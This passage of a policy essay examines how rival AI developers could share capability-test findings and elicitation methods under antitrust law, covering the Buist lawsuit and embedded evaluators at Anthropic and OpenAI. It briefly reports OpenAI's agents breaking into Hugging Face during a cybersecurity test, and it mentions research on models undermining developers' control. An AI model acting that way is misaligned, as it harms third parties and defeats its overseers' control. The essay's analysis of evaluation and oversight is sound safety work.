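Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, also thought existing law could allow for cooperation on safety. He mentioned the 2014 cybersecurity statement and offered to meet any leading developer with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't forbid it. Mondaq quotes all four.

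OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a similar view of the timing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, he supported federal safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin the work. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several routes for joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight.

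These officials and lawyers are probably right that a well-designed exchange of test results can be legal. But a company's lawyers must also consider the cost of defending it. A developer that is 95% sure it would win a case may still decline to share a score that mostly helps its rivals. An exemption would remove most of that cost, and a review letter would remove only part of it.

### The Buist lawsuit

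On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development and so reducing the value of their subscriptions.

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver, Altman's reply, and the other companies' endorsements on the day of the essay. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers wrote that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone and asked governments to support a coordinated effort.

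The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They also don't object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

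SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By late November, a judge had refused to let the company split off (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The court doesn't appear to have decided whether the companies made an agreement or whether it was illegal.

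The lawsuit is about slowing down and doesn't challenge the exchange of test results, but it could still discourage such exchanges. If A privately told B and C about an alarming result and all three then delayed their next models, a plaintiff could use the message as evidence that they had decided together, even if each had decided alone to be cautious. To guard against this, A could record why it shared the finding and avoid suggesting what B or C should do. B and C could record their own reasons for any delay.

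### Would a coordinated pause be legal?

Agreeing to pause development is riskier than exchanging findings because the companies would be agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an output restriction and find it automatically illegal. The firm contrasts this with companies that invest together in safety research but set their own development timetables.

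Alaga and Schuett proposed four kinds of pause, which carry different legal risks. A company that pauses alone under public pressure has made no agreement with a competitor. A contract between developers to pause together carries the greatest risk. The research Act probably wouldn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict members' production or their other research.

A small restriction might be treated differently if a joint test depended on it. For example, A and B could agree not to change the two models under test for two weeks so that their results stay comparable. They would have a good argument that the restriction was part of a legitimate project, especially if both could still work on other models and sell their existing ones.

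The third arrangement, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, seems safer, but the casino case shows its weakness. If every developer knows that its rivals have signed the same terms, and all of them stop work when the auditor reports a failure, a court might infer an agreement between them. The auditor could reduce this risk by reporting only the finding and letting each developer choose its response. But developers could then no longer be sure that their rivals would pause too, which was the main reason for coordinating.

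If a law required developers to pause, they wouldn't need an agreement with one another to do it. They can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust law. Until one exists, A and B face much less antitrust risk if they share a warning and decide separately what to do about it.

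## Where else could the line be drawn?

Developers could divide what they share from what they keep private in at least four other ways. They could share techniques that matter only in one dangerous domain and keep those that help in every domain. They could share whatever their rivals already have or will soon have. They could all send their methods to an outside body, which would test every developer's models and return only findings. Or they could share findings at once and methods later.

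Three things that Company A might own show how these rules differ: its general agent scaffold, its table of how much each technique helped, and its recipe for fine-tuning a model to answer questions about pathogens, including the training examples. In the table, the command line added 19 points, the lasting memory 5, the checker 15 and the critics none. The findings-only rule keeps the scaffold and the recipe private, but it is unclear whether the rule covers the table.

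### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperation between rival countries that also apply to companies. Joint work could advance the most capable AI systems, help a rival catch up with the leader, expose other secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a flaw in shared software.

They judged two kinds of cooperation safer than joint work on evaluations or infrastructure. One is research on verification, which means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. The other is writing shared protocols, which is safer because protocols mostly record what the parties already know.

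In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and both countries were safer if both had them. By the same reasoning, A should be most willing to share a method that helps B handle its model safely and teaches B little else. But Bucknall and colleagues didn't study the benefits of cooperation, so their criteria only help A identify methods it can share with little downside, not decide which of them are worth sharing.

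### Sharing methods that matter in only one domain

A can check how general a method is by trying it on two benchmarks, one of dangerous tasks and one of ordinary work. If e₀ is the plain test, the gain on each benchmark is

S(m, e) − S(m, e₀).

Suppose the pathogen recipe raises A's model from 30% to 55% on biology questions but only from 70% to 71% on office tasks. Under the generality rule, A would share the recipe. If the scaffold adds 24 points on dangerous tasks and 20 on office tasks, A would keep it private. A could still share the recipe by mistake if its office benchmark leaves out work that the recipe improves, such as drug research.

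The rule suits biology best. In cybersecurity, the same skill finds weaknesses for attackers and for customers who want to fix them. In automated AI research, the dangerous ability is nearly the same as the commercially valuable one, so A would share almost nothing.

The rule also favours sharing the methods criminals would most want. A's recipe would have little commercial use for B but would be very useful to someone trying to build a weapon, so A would have to restrict it to a few recipients with strong security.

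Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose such a restricted system. Developers would report details of training, architecture and computing only to government. They would also share test results, incidents and safeguards with independent experts and other participating developers. For biology, the shared information would include the scaffolding and fine-tuning methods used in risk tests, but methods that optimise a model for particular biological abilities would go only to government. A's recipe fits both descriptions. Kolt and colleagues accept that the categories overlap and don't offer a precise way to separate them.

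### Sharing what rivals already have

Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation carries minimal risk of helping a rival catch up when it only codifies shared knowledge. The novelty rule extends this to knowledge that rivals will soon have, but it is harder to judge what that includes. According to Christiano, chain-of-thought prompting first appeared within two months of GPT-3's release, but Wei and colleagues didn't publish their systematic study of it until 2022. A company that knew the technique early couldn't have predicted when its rivals would adopt it.

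A also has to guess what B has now. Suppose A thinks there is a 90% chance that B already has a certain checker, and that sharing it would lose A $10 million if B didn't have it. Sharing the checker then costs A $1 million on average. But B's safety tests also improve only in the 10% of cases where B didn't have it, so the rule reduces the expected benefit of sharing by about as much as the expected cost, a factor of ten.

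The rule works better when a company has a technique but doesn't use it in its safety tests. In the 2025 exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's scaffold discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, which probably made them look less capable of sabotage than they were. A short checklist for testing reasoning models might have prevented this without revealing anything valuable, and shared protocols could help with many similar mistakes.

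Companies might still argue over whose practice becomes the standard. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies tend to use standard-setting to advance their own interests. A developer could, for example, promote a common scaffold that suits its own models.

### Giving the methods to an outside evaluator

The evaluator rule would let B benefit from A's scaffold without seeing it. It could work like this:

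1. Each developer gives the evaluator its best elicitation methods, including code and training data, and access to its newest model with refusals switched off.
2. The evaluator runs each model in a plain test and with its developer's own methods, to check the scores the developer reported.
3. It runs the other developers' methods on the same model and adjusts them where they don't fit.
4. It gives the model's developer the highest score. B learns that its model scores at least 58%, although B had found only 40%.
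5. If the score crosses a threshold, B adds safeguards. The evaluator then attacks those safeguards with the same methods, because B doesn't have them.
6. The evaluator tells everyone else only what the developers agreed in advance, such as which models crossed which thresholds.

If L is the evaluator's library of methods, B's model gets the score

max S(m, e), over all e in L.

This score is still only a lower bound, but it is at least as high as the one B found alone. B also learns that a better method exists, so the evaluator can't hide everything.

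Developers could agree how detailed a finding will be before anyone sees the results. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, has a similar rule. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the aircraft carry certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance.

The evaluator's work would grow quickly with the number of developers and methods. If six developers each contributed five methods, there would be 150 pairings of one company's method with another's model. At two engineer-weeks each, testing them all would take 300 engineer-weeks, or 75 engineers working for four weeks. Quick trial runs could rule out many of the pairings.

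*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The table shows the parts that matter most for elicitation.

| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query it, read its reasoning, use versions without refusal training and switch off safety filters | Brief statements about its tests and techniques | At least 20 business days |
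| 2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words | A detailed description of how it ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal calculations | The design of its scaffolds, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Scaffold designs appear only at level 3. In January 2026, the paper described level 2 as clearly within developers' reach and level 3 as beyond current practice. The evaluator rule would therefore require unusually open sharing of methods. It wouldn't require everything at level 3, because an evaluator can run A's scaffold on B's model without inspecting its internal calculations, and the paper allows companies to mix levels.

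A government institute could do the job instead of a private organisation. Kolt and colleagues say that government recipients need strong information security, technical skill, the authority to respond and independence. They also suggest that only developers who contribute information should receive any. That rule would attract a company that wants to know about its rivals, but not B if B would rather not learn that its model needs expensive safeguards. The companies with the weakest tests might therefore be the least willing to join.

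### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator might want this access. Outsiders had often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release, so they couldn't have caught problems that arose earlier, such as the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

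On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its results. The French technology site Clubic describes the terms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions and can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

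OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can choose its own priorities and elicitation experiments within the agreed access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
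- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the September promise, and Transluce's own description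 supports him.

None of these arrangements appears to include running one developer's scaffold on another developer's model, which is the central step of the evaluator rule. The OpenAI assessments focus more on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards detect it than on what models can do at their best. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though a warning to rivals would be most useful before a release.

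### Leaks, conflicts of interest and weak evaluators

An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns. According to Clubic, Anthropic generally doesn't show METR's team the architecture of its models, because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see that team's work.

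That separation makes leaks less likely, but it would also defeat the evaluator rule. If METR's team at Anthropic can't tell its METR colleagues what it has learned, they can't use Anthropic's methods to test an OpenAI model. A could instead supply its scaffold as software that the evaluator can run but not read. The evaluator would then struggle to adapt the scaffold to B's model, and B couldn't see the transcripts without learning how the scaffold works. A single library of every company's best methods would also be an attractive target for thieves.

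Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another problem. In a CNBC interview quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would pay evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But it is paying Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to be one of its evaluators. In an open letter mentioned in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties. Goodfire's case is similar, since Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

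Evaluators who take no money can still depend on the company for access. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides on its requests for more access. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see the limits. Employees may also be afraid to help evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

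Evaluators can also fall behind the companies they test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) Some earlier evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests.

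Under the evaluator rule, a weak evaluator could do more harm than no evaluator. If A hands over last year's scaffold and keeps its newest one, the evaluator might tell B that B's model scores 45%. B and the public would probably trust that figure more than B's own tests. The evaluator could partly guard against this by trying to reproduce A's published 61%. If nothing in the evaluator's library gets A's model that high, A has held something back. This check doesn't catch methods that A never used in a published result.

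Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if a company gives evaluators' findings little weight in its decisions.

### Sharing findings now and methods later

Sharing A's method after a delay would protect A's commercial lead for a limited time. If B would find the method by itself after nine months and A shares it after three, A loses six months of its lead, and B's safety tests improve six months earlier than they otherwise would. A longer delay would reduce both effects equally, and a nine-month delay would eliminate them.

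The delay rule works better when a method loses its commercial value before it loses its value for safety. This might happen once A has trained a technique into its next model, as developers did with chain of thought. Other companies could still use the old prompt or scaffold to test older models that people have downloaded or stolen. Google DeepMind reportedly introduced a similar delay, a six-month embargo on some research papers, though it doesn't come with a promise to share findings immediately.

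A fixed delay may also end too late. If B releases its model two months after A's warning, B will have tested it with its own weaker scaffold. Ideally A would share the method before B's launch, but asking B for the launch date could raise competition law problems. A could start the delay at its own release date instead.

Developers often delay findings too. OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. The case is less convincing for a capability score, because other developers could use the warning while the company works on safeguards. Those developers could receive the score privately before the public does.

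Kolt and colleagues leave the timing of reports open. They ask whether developers should report a set number of days before or after a release, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. They also ask whether government and other developers should receive reports at different times.

### The same three items under each rule

| Rule | General agent scaffold | Table of which techniques helped | Fine-tuning recipe for pathogens | Who pays for a mistake |
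|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings-only | A keeps it | Unclear | A keeps it | The public, if B's tests stay too weak |
| Generality | A keeps it | A shares only the rows about domain-specific techniques | A shares it with trusted rivals | A, if the recipe also improves products. The public, if it leaks |
| Novelty | A shares the familiar parts | A shares the rows about well-known techniques | A shares it if rivals have something similar | A, if it overestimates its rivals. The public, if it underestimates them |
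| Evaluator | Only the evaluator gets it | Only the evaluator gets it | Only the evaluator gets it | Every contributor, if the evaluator leaks. The public, if its tests are weak |
| Delay | A shares it later | A shares the scores now and the techniques later | A shares it later, if at all | A, if the delay is too short. The public, if it is too long |

A bears most of the harm from sharing too much, unless the method is itself dangerous, while other people bear most of the harm from sharing too little. A will therefore tend towards secrecy whenever it applies a rule to its own methods, for example by deciding that a borderline technique is general or that its rivals don't have it yet. An advantage of the evaluator rule is that once A has handed over a method, somebody else decides which models to test with it.

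The best rule also depends on the item. For the general scaffold, the evaluator rule does most to improve B's tests while protecting A's product. The novelty rule may be enough in software engineering, where the basic parts of a good scaffold are already public. For the table, the delay rule fits best, since A can report immediately that its techniques added 39 points and name the techniques later.

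The recipe is the hardest item to classify as shared or private, because sharing it carries little commercial risk but a large security risk. It is unsafe to circulate widely, even after a delay or with evidence that rivals have something similar. A government institute with biology experts is probably the safest recipient, and it could run the recipe on each developer's model. B would still need to check its safeguards against the recipe each time it updated its model, so the institute would have to repeat the test or lend B the recipe under strict conditions.
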